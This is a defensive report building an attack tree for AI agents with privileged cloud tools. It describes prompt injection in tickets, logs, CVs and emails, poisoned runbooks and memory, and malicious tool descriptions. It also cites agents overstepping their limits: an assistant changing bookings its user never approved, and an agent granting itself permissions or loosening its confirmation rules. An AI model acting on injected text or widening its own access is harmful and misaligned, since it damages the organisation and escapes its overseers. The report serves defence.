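# Attack trees for AI agents with privileged cloud tools

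## Attack trees and cloud agents: the background

An attack tree is a diagram that starts from something an attacker wants and breaks it down, level by level, into the ways of getting it. Security engineers draw these trees to find a system's weak points before an attacker does. AI agents with permissions in a company's cloud now need such a diagram. These agents are programs built around a large language model (LLM) that can restart services, edit settings and change who has access to what. The old ways of breaking into a cloud account, such as using a stolen password, also work against these agents. The agents add a risk that ordinary administration scripts do not have, because anybody who can put text in front of the model has some chance of influencing what it does next.

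### Roots, leaves and a safe

Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, explained the method to readers of a programmers' magazine with the example of a safe. The goal, opening the safe, stands at the top as the root. Below it come the ways of reaching it, and each of those can have children of its own. A step that nobody breaks down further is a leaf. Part of his tree looks like this in outline:

- Open the safe (OR)
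  - Pick the lock
  - Cut the safe open
  - Install the safe badly, so that it opens easily later
  - Learn the combination (OR)
    - Find it written down
    - Get it from the owner (OR)
      - Bribe the owner
      - Eavesdrop (AND)
        - Listen to the owner's conversation
        - Get the owner to say the combination

An attacker reaches an OR node by reaching any one of its children, and an AND node only by reaching all of them. Eavesdropping is an AND node because the attacker has to be listening and the owner has to say the number aloud.

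After building the tree, the analyst can mark each leaf as possible or impossible and work upwards. An OR node is possible if any of its children is, and an AND node is possible only if all of its children are. In Schneier's example of a safe, the only possible attacks under his marks are cutting it open and bribing the owner, and a better lock would prevent neither. The analyst can also calculate costs up the tree, using slightly different rules.

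Drawing an attack tree is one form of threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system, what they want and how they could get it, so that defenders can focus on what matters most. Schneier thinks calling a system "secure" means little without saying from whom and for how long. His second example was PGP, a program for encrypting email. Its users argued about the length of the encryption key, but the tree showed much easier ways to read a message, such as recording what the victim types. A team with a cloud agent can make the same mistake if it spends months making the model resist malicious text but leaves the agent's password in a shared file.

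Schneier acknowledged the method's limits. An analyst may forget an attack, so he advised giving the tree to someone else to extend, over several months if necessary. Each goal needs its own tree. The analyst also has to know something about the attackers, since a bored graduate student will rarely try bribery, while organised criminals can pay for expensive attacks and may accept the risk of jail.

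### An agent on call

A company might use an incident-response agent to look after its online shop. An agent is a language model in a program loop that lets it choose and call tools. In the loop that *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes, the model first takes in its context, which is all the text it reads before it acts. It then proposes an action as a structured call that names an operation and its parameters. An execution layer carries out the call, and the result joins the context for the next round. No programmer fixes the order of the calls in advance, because the model chooses each one based on the context at that step.

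Suppose the shop's checkout page slows down an hour after a routine software release. An alert starts the agent. It searches the logs, opens a customer's complaint ticket, and looks up the runbook, the staff's instructions for known faults. It concludes that a new limit on database connections is too low. It can now restart the checkout service, edit the configuration, or apply infrastructure code. These are privileged tools, meaning that a call to one can change live infrastructure, data, permissions or configuration.

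*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and IT systems, describes a nearly identical case. The survey's agent also investigates a slowdown after a release and proposes a remedy, but any write action then goes through policy checks and a small trial rollout. The shop's agent has more authority than published research yet supports. Of the 28 LLM-related works that Bilal and colleagues audited directly, 13 describe operational systems, and none demonstrates an agent that broadly makes and verifies changes on its own.

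The agent acts on the shop through several ordinary cloud components. One is the cloud role, a named set of permissions that a program can take on. An agent whose role permits deleting a database can delete it even if the agent's written instructions forbid that.

An access token is a string of characters that the program sends with each request to prove that it may act under the role. Many tokens are bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) therefore treats the theft and reuse of a token as a separate threat from the manipulation of an agent, because a thief can use the token from somewhere else without involving the model. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly by six agencies from five countries, theft becomes easier when organisations leave keys and tokens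 unchanged for long periods, share them between agents or protect them poorly. Saul (2026), who heads the incident-response team for customers of Amazon's cloud, puts cataloguing these non-human identities first in his list of preparations.

With infrastructure as code, engineers describe servers, networks and permissions in text files, and a tool changes the live cloud to match. One edited line can open a private network to the internet. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to other software. A company may write its own MCP server or use one from a third party.

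The last piece of background is change approval, in which someone with authority over a system reviews a proposed change before it takes effect. Bilal and colleagues want approval records to contain the approver's role, the decision and the material reviewed. That material includes the diff (an exact statement of what will change and where), the check results and the rollout plan.

### Why text is a way in

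Prompt injection is text that a model follows as an instruction even though the text's author had no authority to instruct the model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him, and the model does. The candidate never had access to the system. This is indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrives in content the system processes.

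David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing the user's text to the database in a way that stops it from being read as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation between instructions and data. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, which might include both a company's instructions and a job candidate's CV. Developers can mark the untrusted parts or train the model to give them less weight, which makes attacks less likely to succeed. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate the vulnerability completely.

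The shop's agent reads such text every time it runs. Its logs contain search terms and delivery notes that strangers typed, and the ticket contains a customer's complaint word for word. The agent's authority makes this text dangerous rather than just a nuisance. Security engineers have called this the confused deputy problem since the 1980s.

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing file was in the same directory, and one user named it as the destination for that output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the billing file. Every component had worked as its designers intended. The compiler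 had authority from two sources, its own permissions and the user's request, but no way to indicate which one it was using.

A confused deputy, then, is a program with legitimate authority that somebody induces to use it for a person who lacks that authority. Writers on agents draw the boundary in different places. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) has a narrow definition. Let $R$ be the set of permitted pairs of a subject and a resource. The agent is a confused deputy when an authenticated user asks for something and

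$$(s_{\text{user}}, s_{\text{target}}) \notin R \quad \text{while} \quad (s_{\text{agent}}, s_{\text{target}}) \in R.$$

The Australian Signals Directorate gives an example in which an employee outside the privileged IT group asks an agent that installs security patches to patch all machines and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which the employee could not have done directly. *Delegation Without Trust* extends the term to injected content, where the person behind the request may not be a user of the system. This wider sense suits the shop better because its customers can write into its tickets and logs without being users of the agent.

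*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives three differences that make an agent worse than Hardy's compiler: the decision depends on a prompt and on probability, the authority passes through a chain of people, programs and services, and the hostile request comes inside a document, an email or a tool's response instead of as an explicit command. The paper follows one such request through a payment system. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that asks for a payment. The agent hands this request to a finance agent without passing on the read-only restriction. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can verify who is calling, but it cannot detect that a sentence in an email caused the call.

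Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would use its own for the statistics, so it could never confuse the two. This remedy partly carries over to agents, because narrow permissions limit what any manipulation can achieve. But the shop's agent needs write access to the checkout service to do its job, and an attacker may want to change that same service. How the agent uses its access still depends on the text it reads. David C therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", whose risk designers can reduce but not remove.

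He also repeats a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. It is a good rule, but an incident-response agent that reads text from customers while holding write permissions routinely breaks it.

### Four trust zones

Bilal and colleagues divide an operational system into four zones by how much a defender should trust what is in them. The shop's parts fall into the zones as follows.

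| Zone | Contents according to Bilal and colleagues | Parts of the shop's system |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted inputs | Tickets, external documents, log lines that users can influence, chat transcripts | Customer tickets, application logs, alerts that quote those logs |
| Semi-trusted evidence stores | Internal runbooks, reports on past incidents, baselines | The checkout runbook, notes on earlier slowdowns |
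| Privileged tools | Interfaces for making changes, restart actions, ticketing actions | The restart, configuration and infrastructure-code tools, the MCP servers that offer them, the role and token that unlock them |
| Verification and governance | Policy as code (machine-readable rules that decide which actions may go ahead), validators, simulators, approvals, tamper-evident audit records | The rules that check a change, the engineer who approves it, the record of what the agent did |

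The model is outside the zones. It receives text from the first two and sends calls to the third. An attacker who wants to change the shop therefore doesn't need to break into a tool if he can influence the text the agent reads before using it. Bilal and colleagues base much of their threat model on this point.

Some parts of the shop belong to more than one zone. The ticket system is an untrusted input when the agent reads a complaint and a privileged tool when the agent closes the ticket. Text can also move from the first zone into the second. If an engineer pastes a customer's suggested fix into the runbook, a stranger's words look like company procedure the next time the agent reads them. Bilal and colleagues count runbooks as only semi-trusted for related reasons. Although runbooks are valuable, they go out of date and an attacker can poison them.

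Their one hard requirement is that the model must have no way around the fourth zone. To meet it, they use a propose-commit split, in which the model may draft a change but only a separate mechanism can apply it. The requirement is easy to violate by accident. If the shop keeps its policy rules in the same store of configuration files that the agent may edit, the agent can rewrite the rules meant to restrain it.

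### What counts as an unauthorised production change

The root of the attack tree for the shop's agent is an unauthorised production change, meaning a change to a live system that no one with the authority to approve it has approved in that form. The six branches are interface abuse, identity compromise, context manipulation, tool compromise, policy tampering and approval bypass. Whether an event counts as an unauthorised production change depends on how one interprets "production", "change" and "authorised".

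Production includes every system that customers, staff or other live systems currently depend on, along with its data, permissions and configuration. A test copy of the shop is outside production as long as it is separate from the live shop. If the two share a database or a credential, an action in the test copy can change production. The systems that release software are also part of production, because a change to them affects whatever they release next.

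A change is any action that alters the state of such a system, however briefly. A restart counts, since it can cut off customers in the middle of a payment, and so does a bad setting that somebody reverses five minutes later. Reading a log or drafting a diff that nobody applies does not count. Stealing customer data, or flooding the knowledge base until the agent stops responding to incidents, may do serious harm without reaching this root, so those goals need separate trees.

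Authorisation is the hardest of the three to define, because in cloud systems it is easily confused with permission. The agent's role sets its permissions, which determine what it *can* do. Authorisation is a decision, by a person with authority over the system, that a change with specific content may be made to a specific target. That person can also authorise a class of actions in advance. For example, the head of the checkout team might allow the agent to restart the service up to twice an hour. A third restart within the hour is then unauthorised, even though the cloud accepts the call. Approval of a diff does not cover a version edited afterwards, and approval is not valid if the approver received a false account of what the change would do.

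This definition does not require an attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a reminder that Australia's cyber security centre issued in August 2026 about an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had approved neither step, and the assistant could not undo the removal. A production agent can go wrong in the same way. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the hypothetical example of an agent told to maximise uptime that switches off security updates because they cause reboots.

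Official guidance tends to separate such events from attacks. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary instructed. An action that results from prompt injection counts as instructed and is not the primary cause of such an incident. NIST is also considering a two-part update of its general incident guidance, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents, and the other would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

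That separation makes sense for people responding to an incident, because after an attack an intruder may still be inside the network. It matters less to people designing the controls, because a role without permission to delete the orders database prevents the deletion whether a hostile ticket or a misread runbook prompted it. The shop's tree therefore keeps one root for both and separately records the threat source, meaning whoever or whatever could start a path through the tree. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes similar advice from the NCSC, which tells organisations to consider both an agent that misunderstands its task and one that somebody has manipulated.

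The shared root complicates Schneier's arithmetic. His use of costs depends on an attacker who compares paths and chooses a cheap one. A model that misreads a runbook makes no such comparison, so a defender can't use a leaf's cost to estimate how often an honest mistake will end up there.

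## The six branches below an unauthorised production change

A change the shop's agent makes passes through up to six points. Someone or something sends a request. A credential shows who is calling. The model reads its context and proposes an action, and a tool carries it out. Rules limit what the agent may do, and an engineer must approve some changes before they take effect. The shop makes a different assumption at each point, and each branch of the tree lists the ways one of those assumptions can fail.

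| Point | What the shop assumes | Branch if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Only people entitled to ask for a change can get the agent to make it | Interface abuse |
| Credential | Whoever presents a credential is the person or program it belongs to | Identity compromise |
| Context | The material that the agent reads as evidence is accurate and doesn't give orders | Context manipulation |
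| Tool | A tool does what the agent asked and nothing else | Tool compromise |
| Rules | The rules in force are the ones that their owner set | Policy tampering |
| Consent | The change that runs is the exact change that an entitled person agreed to | Approval bypass |

No published attack tree appears to combine this root with these six branches, so the division is one workable choice among several. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) has the closest example, in which an attacker steals a developer's credentials to release software with a back door. The attack works only if the developer installs a malicious MCP server, hidden instructions reach the agent, the server can access stored credentials, and the agent can connect to an outside address. That tree follows a single route in detail, whereas the shop needs to cover many.

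*Agents Under Attack* (Reiner, 2025) divides attacks on agents into only two groups. Attacks in the first group use traditional access through the server, its credentials or its software supply chain, and those in the second use text that reaches the language model. This division is a useful reminder that much of the tree would exist without a model. But it puts a stolen token and a malicious update in the same group, although different controls stop them.

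### The tree in outline

In the shop's simplest design, the restart and configuration tools act immediately within standing limits, while infrastructure code needs an engineer's approval first. Each branch then has at least one route to the root that doesn't depend on the other branches, so every node above the leaves is an OR node.

- Unauthorised change to the shop's production system (OR)
  - Interface abuse (OR)
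    - An outsider reaches a channel that accepts requests for the agent
    - An employee asks for a change that they have no right to make
    - Another program passes on a request and drops its restrictions
  - Identity compromise (OR)
    - An attacker signs in as an engineer
    - An attacker uses the agent's token without the agent
    - An attacker uses the credential of another workload, such as an MCP server
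  - Context manipulation (OR)
    - The model follows an instruction in a ticket, log or document
    - False evidence leads the model to a wrong diagnosis
    - A poisoned runbook or memory entry influences later runs
  - Tool compromise (OR)
    - A tool's description misleads the model
    - A tool's code or server does something other than what the agent asked
    - An update replaces a tool that the shop had approved
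  - Policy tampering (OR)
    - A person without authority changes the rules or the agent's permissions
    - The agent changes rules that it can write to
    - The checking program loads the wrong version of the rules
  - Approval bypass (OR)
    - A change takes a route on which nobody has to approve it
    - A change differs from the version that the approver saw
    - The approver lacks authority or receives a false account

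A commit gate is a mechanism outside the model that checks policy and approval before a change takes effect. If every write had to pass one, some of these branches would become AND nodes, because the attacker would also have to get past the gate.

To tell the branches apart after an incident, investigators need records that the model cannot write or edit, because the agent under investigation may also be the program that reports what happened. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) treats such a report as a claim by the agent that may be incomplete. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a better record of a tool call, which links the session, the plan, the call and the token that carried the permission. The record also includes the version of the policy that allowed the call and the number of times the plan has changed since the user approved it.

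Storing the full text of everything the agent reads would be expensive, so *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends records made of identifiers, labels and hashes, with pointers to the content. A hash is a short value calculated from a file, and in practice any edit to the file changes the hash.

### Interface abuse

In interface abuse, someone who is not entitled to request a change asks the agent for it through a channel that is working normally. Suppose the shop's engineers post requests to the agent in a chat channel that the whole company can use. A warehouse employee asks the agent to switch off a fraud check that keeps delaying orders. The agent's role permits the edit, and the agent makes it without the employee having stolen or hidden anything. The Australian Signals Directorate's example of the employee who gets a patching agent to delete firewall logs also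 belongs in this branch.

This is possible when the person can reach the channel and the agent acts on its own authority without checking theirs. An outsider needs a channel open to the internet, such as an alert address that accepts messages from any sender. Other programs can also pass on a request without the requester's permission limits. *SOK* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks on the components that agents load and call at run time, describes how a component with few privileges can trigger a highly privileged tool by sending a message in ordinary language. If the shop let its customer-service chatbot hand problems to the incident agent, a customer's request might look like a colleague's when it arrived.

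The asset that fails first is the link between a request and a person entitled to make it. To protect that link, the shop can check the requester's permissions as well as the agent's. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, describes one way to do this. A gateway exchanges the user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent, and each tool allows only what both of them may do. If $R$ is again the set of permitted pairs of a subject and a resource, a call goes through only when

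$$(s_{\text{user}}, s_{\text{target}}) \in R \quad \text{and} \quad (s_{\text{agent}}, s_{\text{target}}) \in R.$$

Checking the user's permissions at the gateway rules out the narrow form of the confused deputy. The check doesn't cover a run that an alert starts, because no user is present. The organisation has to give alerts their own short list of permitted actions.

Interface abuse shows up in a record that lists the verified sender of the request alongside the change, because the sender couldn't have made that change directly. If the cloud's audit log lists only the agent, the warehouse employee's edit looks like routine work.

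### Identity compromise

Here the attacker uses a credential that belongs to an engineer, the agent or another workload (any running program with its own identity). An attacker who has signed in as the on-call engineer can ask the agent for a change, and every check on the requester will pass. An attacker with the agent's token can call the cloud directly. The MCP server that runs the configuration tool may hold a separate credential, and an attacker who stole it could change the shop's settings without using the agent.

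The attacker needs to reach a credential that is still valid and works from their location. Reiner points out that anyone who gets onto the server where an agent runs can take the agent's credentials or rewrite its code. The damage may extend well beyond that server. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) notes in its threat taxonomy that someone who steals an agent's tokens gains the agent's authority over the external services those tokens unlock.

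The first failure is in the credential, which no longer proves who is calling. Podala Narasimha recommends a separate identity for every agent and short-lived tokens that only one service will accept. These measures limit how long a stolen token is useful, but a thief may act within minutes.

For that reason, the shop also needs limits that apply to the identity no matter which program is using it. Podala Narasimha gives an example policy for Kubernetes, a system for running software across groups of servers. The policy blocks any request from an agent's identity to delete certain kinds of workload, reduce them to zero running copies or modify them in the areas reserved for the cluster's own control software. Kubernetes enforces the policy at the interface that receives every change, so it still applies if a thief uses a stolen token and bypasses the agent's gateway. The thief can still make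 any change that the policy allows. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how often these controls stop an attack.

To detect the use of a stolen agent token, the shop has to compare the cloud's audit log with the gateway's log. The audit log will contain a call under the agent's role that has no matching tool call in the gateway's log. An engineer's stolen session is harder to spot because the agent did receive the request, so the two logs will match. The sign-in log may still show an unfamiliar device or location.

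### Context manipulation

Context manipulation happens when material the agent reads as evidence alters what it proposes. Prompt injection is the best-known form, but an attacker can also mislead the agent without giving it any instruction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes telemetry, the logs and measurements a system produces about itself, as a channel an adversary can write to. It cites work in which crafted requests planted misleading telemetry and led operations agents to compromise their own clusters.

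Manipulated text can persist after the run in which the agent first reads it. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which automates attack tests on agents, uses the term "poison propagation" for untrusted instructions or false information that enter memory, configuration or task history and are later treated as trusted. One example is a false note that the user has already approved something.

*When Context Gets Root* (2026) shows that an attacker needs little control. In its threat model, the attacker controls some files that the agent may read and whatever the agent derives from them, but not the user's request, the developer's instructions, the tool permissions or the approval policy. The attacker never deceives the user. The attack succeeds if the agent takes a security-sensitive action that the user did not authorise. For the shop, the preconditions are a place where an outsider can write, a reason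 for the agent to read it, and a tool that can change something.

The asset at stake is the "integrity of operational truth", Bilal and colleagues' term for accurate knowledge of what is happening in the system. They list it separately from the integrity of changes, which covers what was applied, where and why. The distinction matters because an agent can carry out a change correctly and record it accurately while acting on a false diagnosis.

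No control fully closes this branch, but several can narrow it. Bilal and colleagues recommend checking one signal against an independent one. If the logs indicate that the database has reached its connection limit but the database's own counters show plenty of free connections, the agent should stop. For runbooks, they propose that the agent retrieve only signed or reviewed documents and filter them by owner and age.

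The most dependable protection is to limit what a manipulated agent can do. Podala Narasimha assumes that a successful injection gives the attacker full control over the agent's later tool choices and their parameters, and requires every control to hold even then. Reiner illustrates the need for such limits with an automated code-review system, where an attacker who can write only to a minor documentation repository steers the system's agents into changing a product's code, because one of them has permission to write to every repository.

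A standing approval makes it harder to tell whether such an attack reaches the root. If hidden text prompts a restart that the head of the checkout team approved in advance, the change is unauthorised only if the approval included a condition, such as a confirmed fault. The team should write that condition down when it grants the approval.

According to *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, an organisation may have to show after an incident which external content the agent accessed, what instructions it contained, which policy checks applied and what the agent did next. For the shop, this means listing the items in the context before each proposal, with their sources and hashes. The telltale sign is a proposed value or target that appears only in text an outsider wrote.

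### Tool compromise

In tool compromise, a tool does something other than what the agent asked, or its description leads the agent to ask for the wrong thing. The fault may lie in the tool's code, its description, the server that offers it or an update. *SOK* separates failures in selecting tools and loading code from failures in how the agent uses a legitimate tool. If the shop's agent restarts the wrong service with a legitimate restart tool, the cause belongs in another branch.

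Descriptions are part of the tool because the model reads them to decide when and how to call it. Users often see only part of that text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that a malicious tool doesn't need access to files or email because its description can lead the model to use trusted tools that do. A server can also present a harmless description during the shop's review and change it later. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* warns that a spoofed automatic installer or update can add malicious components or change the system's configuration with the privileges of an installation.

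This attack is possible only if the attacker controls the tool's author, server or distribution channel, and the shop keeps trusting the tool after an initial check. The tool's code or definition loses its integrity first.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends that the supplier sign each tool's definition and that the user's system pin it by its hash. Any change should require a new approval, and reviewers should see all the text that the model receives. Schneider points out that a server can still pass this check if it changes its behaviour but keeps its definition. The shop therefore also has to run each server in isolation, with only the permissions that its tools need.

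Two records would expose a compromised tool. The first is a hash of the tool's definition, saved with every call, which will stop matching the approved hash if the description changes. The second is the cloud's log, which the shop must compare with the call to detect altered behaviour. If the agent asked only for a restart but the log also shows a new firewall rule, the tool did more than the agent asked.

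### Policy tampering

Policy tampering occurs when someone or something changes the rules on permitted actions without authority over those rules. The rules include policy as code, the agent's role permissions, the lists of approved sources and the settings for when the agent must ask a person. Because permissions and configuration are part of production, the edit is itself an unauthorised production change. The attacker reaches the root of the tree as soon as the new rule takes effect and can use the extra freedom later.

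The agent may make the edit itself. *AutoRedClaw* calls this "self-modification" and gives three examples: lowering the requirements for confirmation, adopting overly broad tool preferences, and adding an attacker-controlled source to a persistent list of approved sources. A less visible route requires no edit to the rules. If the checking program loads last month's version, it will enforce the old, looser limits even though the shop has since tightened them.

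All these routes need write access to either the rules or the setting that selects which version applies, so the main control is to keep both out of the configuration store that the agent edits during incidents. Podala Narasimha goes further and excludes secrets, token creation and the objects that define permissions from agents' roles, because access to any of them offers a direct path to greater privileges. A team other than the agent's users should review changes to the rules.

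The rule set is the first asset to lose its integrity, which makes later misuse hard to see. Once the rules permit the deletion of a database, the log shows the deletion as an action that passed its policy check. *Clawed and Dangerous* sketches an audit record that includes the policy version, so an investigator can look for a decision that relied on a version that didn't come from a reviewed change, or on one that the shop had already replaced.

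### Approval bypass

An approval bypass occurs when a change runs without valid approval for that exact change. The change may have taken a route that avoids the approval system, so nobody was asked. An engineer may have approved a diff that somebody then edited before it ran. Or the approval may have been invalid because the approver had no authority over the checkout service or because the explanation shown to them was false.

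*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, lists similar cases under two headings. "Policy bypass" covers direct calls to a provider that avoid the system's controls, and "human approval spoofing" covers fake approvers and misleading review material. The shop's tree puts both in this branch because nobody has altered the rules in either case.

The preconditions are a way to write to production from outside the approval system, or a gap between what the approver sees and what runs. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* lists flooding reviewers with alerts and approval requests as a threat. But by the shop's definition, a tired engineer with the right authority who approves an accurate diff has still authorised the change, so the change doesn't reach this root, even if the decision was terrible.

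The first asset to fail is the approval record, which should tie one decision to one change. The shop can make that tie checkable by storing the hash of the diff in the record. The program that applies changes then calculates the hash of what it is about to run and proceeds only if

$$h(d_{\text{run}}) = h(d_{\text{approved}}).$$

Checking the hash catches a later edit but not a false explanation, since a misled approver will have approved the correct hash. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* therefore combines strong identification of the approver with a review package that nobody can alter. The organisation should also generate the diff from the change itself, so the engineer doesn't rely on the agent's summary. To close the remaining routes, Podala Narasimha gives the agent no network path to the Kubernetes interface. The agent has to go through tool servers behind the gateway, which hold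 the credentials.

The records reveal an unauthorised change if the applied change has no matching approval, its hash differs from the approved one, or the approver's role didn't cover that system. If the approver was given a false account of the change, the approval, hash and role will all look correct, and only the saved review material can show the deception.

### Classifying borderline cases

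Many attacks break several of the six assumptions in the table above before they reach production. The shop needs a rule for placing them, or two analysts will put the same path in different branches and count it twice. A simple rule is to **classify each path by the assumption it breaks first**. The analyst also notes each later failure on the path and considers a control for it.

**A malicious ticket comment.** A customer comments on his own ticket, which he is entitled to do. An engineer asks the agent to investigate the ticket, and the model follows an instruction in the comment. The request and credentials were genuine, so the first failure is in the context, and the path counts as context manipulation.

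*Comment and Control* (2026) describes a harder version, in which an authorised user reviews the attacker's harmless text and starts the agent, but the attacker replaces the text with malicious text before the agent retrieves it. This is still not an approval bypass, because the user reviewed a comment and never saw a proposed change.

The path is instead interface abuse if the ticket system treats every comment that mentions the agent as a command. The first failure then occurs at the request, because the customer has no right to give the agent orders. The comment's wording might be the same in both cases, but the remedy differs. The shop can stop customers from issuing commands, whereas the agent has to read their complaints to do its work.

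**Using a stolen agent token without the agent** is identity compromise. But if the attacker got the token by planting text that made the agent reveal it, context manipulation came first and the theft is a later step in that path. An investigator who starts from the cloud's log may not know at first how the token got out, so identity compromise is a sensible provisional label.

Suppose the cloud refuses one of an agent's calls, and the agent adds the missing permission to its own permission file to finish the job. Nobody has asked it to make the edit, and nothing it has read is false. The rules fail first, so the path belongs to policy tampering, with model error as the threat source. If hidden text in a ticket prompted the edit, the path belongs to context manipulation. If an employee without authority asked for it, the path belongs to interface abuse. Removing the agent's write access to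 the file blocks all three paths.

The rule places a large share of paths under context manipulation because most attacks that work through the model begin with text. A team that set its budget by counting the paths in each branch would therefore spend too little on policy and approval controls, which stop many of those paths at later steps.

### Comparison with the OWASP list

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, released a list of ten risks for AI agents on 9 December 2025, after work with more than 100 experts (OWASP, 2025). The list covers all kinds of agents and many sorts of harm, whereas the shop's tree starts from a single outcome. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) summarises the ten entries, and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* briefly defines them. Going by those accounts, the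 entries fit the tree as follows.

| OWASP entry | Place in the shop's tree |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Context manipulation |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | No single branch |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Identity compromise; interface abuse if an unentitled requester benefits from the agent's privileges |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Tool compromise |
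| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | No branch; a later step on several paths |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Context manipulation |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Interface abuse, or identity compromise if the sender uses another agent's credential |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | No branch; concerns how far the damage spreads |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Approval bypass |
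| ASI10 Rogue Agents | No branch; a threat source |

In the tree, two entries from the OWASP list, ASI01 and ASI06, are children of the context branch. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes ASI01 as the manipulation of an agent's natural-language input, and ASI06 as the planting of false knowledge that may affect behaviour across sessions. The difference matters when cleaning up after an attack, because poisoned memory remains after the run ends.

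Four entries have no branch of their own because the list mixes causes, effects and actors. ASI02 covers an agent's misuse of legitimate tools rather than tool compromise. TechRepublic attributes such misuse to ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs, and only the last of these has an obvious place in the tree. Unexpected code execution is usually an intermediate step in an attack, for instance to reach a token. Cascading failures follow the first bad change and help determine its blast radius, which is the damage one action or credential can do. A rogue agent could start a path through policy tampering or approval bypass, and the tree records it as the threat source.

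None of the ten summaries is mainly about tampering with the rules. The closest are ASI03, which applies if the agent gives itself more access, and ASI10, which applies if it does so unprompted. A team that used only this list as a checklist could easily leave the agent's policy files writable.

The list is still useful as a set of labels. Schneider tags each node of an attack tree with an OWASP entry, then consults a mapping that OWASP published in May 2026. The mapping links the ten entries to the requirements of AIUC-1, a standard that independent auditors use to certify AI agents. Two of those requirements, preventing unauthorised agent actions and restricting unsafe tool calls, are each among the main matches for six of the ten entries.

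Schneider warns that a match shows only that a requirement is relevant to a risk. The analyst still has to find the control that blocks the node. Where the standard has no suitable requirement, he marks the control as compensating and gives the tree node as its justification, so that nobody removes it when the company next aligns its controls with the standard.

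## Calculating with the tree, and what a commit gate changes

The outline of the shop's tree lists many ways to reach an unauthorised production change, but it doesn't show which branch the team should work on first. To decide, the team can put a number on each leaf and carry the numbers up to the root. The result depends as much on the tree's shape, which a commit gate changes, as on the numbers.

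### What a tree stands for

Schneier showed how to build and read attack trees but didn't define exactly what a tree means. Mauw and Oostdijk, in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, defined a tree as representing a collection of attacks, where each attack is the collection of leaves that an attacker has to carry out. The intermediate levels only help the analyst think, so two teams can draw different-looking trees that describe the same attacks.

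An attack is minimal if leaving out any one of its leaves makes it fail. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) gives the example of stealing a PIN code. The thief can take the notebook that contains it, or can intercept transactions and break their weak encryption. Taking the notebook is a minimal attack, and so are the two cryptographic steps together. Doing all three also works, but it isn't minimal because the thief doesn't need all three. If each of the shop's six branches counts as a single leaf, the tree has six minimal attacks of one leaf each.

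A plain AND node doesn't specify the order in which an attacker reaches its children. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) formally defines an ordered AND node, which an attacker reaches only by reaching its children in a fixed sequence. On one route in the paper's file-server example, the attacker has to gain an ordinary user's access before raising it to an administrator's. On the other route, the attacker has to exploit flaws in two components, in either order. The shop needs an ordered AND node wherever somebody edits a diff after an engineer has approved it, because the engineer could see an edit made before the approval. Order doesn't change an attack's total cost, but it can change how long the attack takes. For example, a two-hour step and a three-hour step take five hours in sequence and three hours in parallel.

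### Rules for carrying numbers upwards

The rule at each node depends on what the team wants to know.

| Question about the root | OR node | AND node |
|---|---|---|
| What does the cheapest attack cost? | Smallest child value | Sum of the child values |
| How much skill does the easiest attack need? | Smallest child value | Largest child value |
| How probable is the single likeliest attack? | Largest child value | Product of the child values |
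| How probable is it that at least one attack succeeds? | $1-\prod_i (1-p_i)$ | $\prod_i p_i$ |

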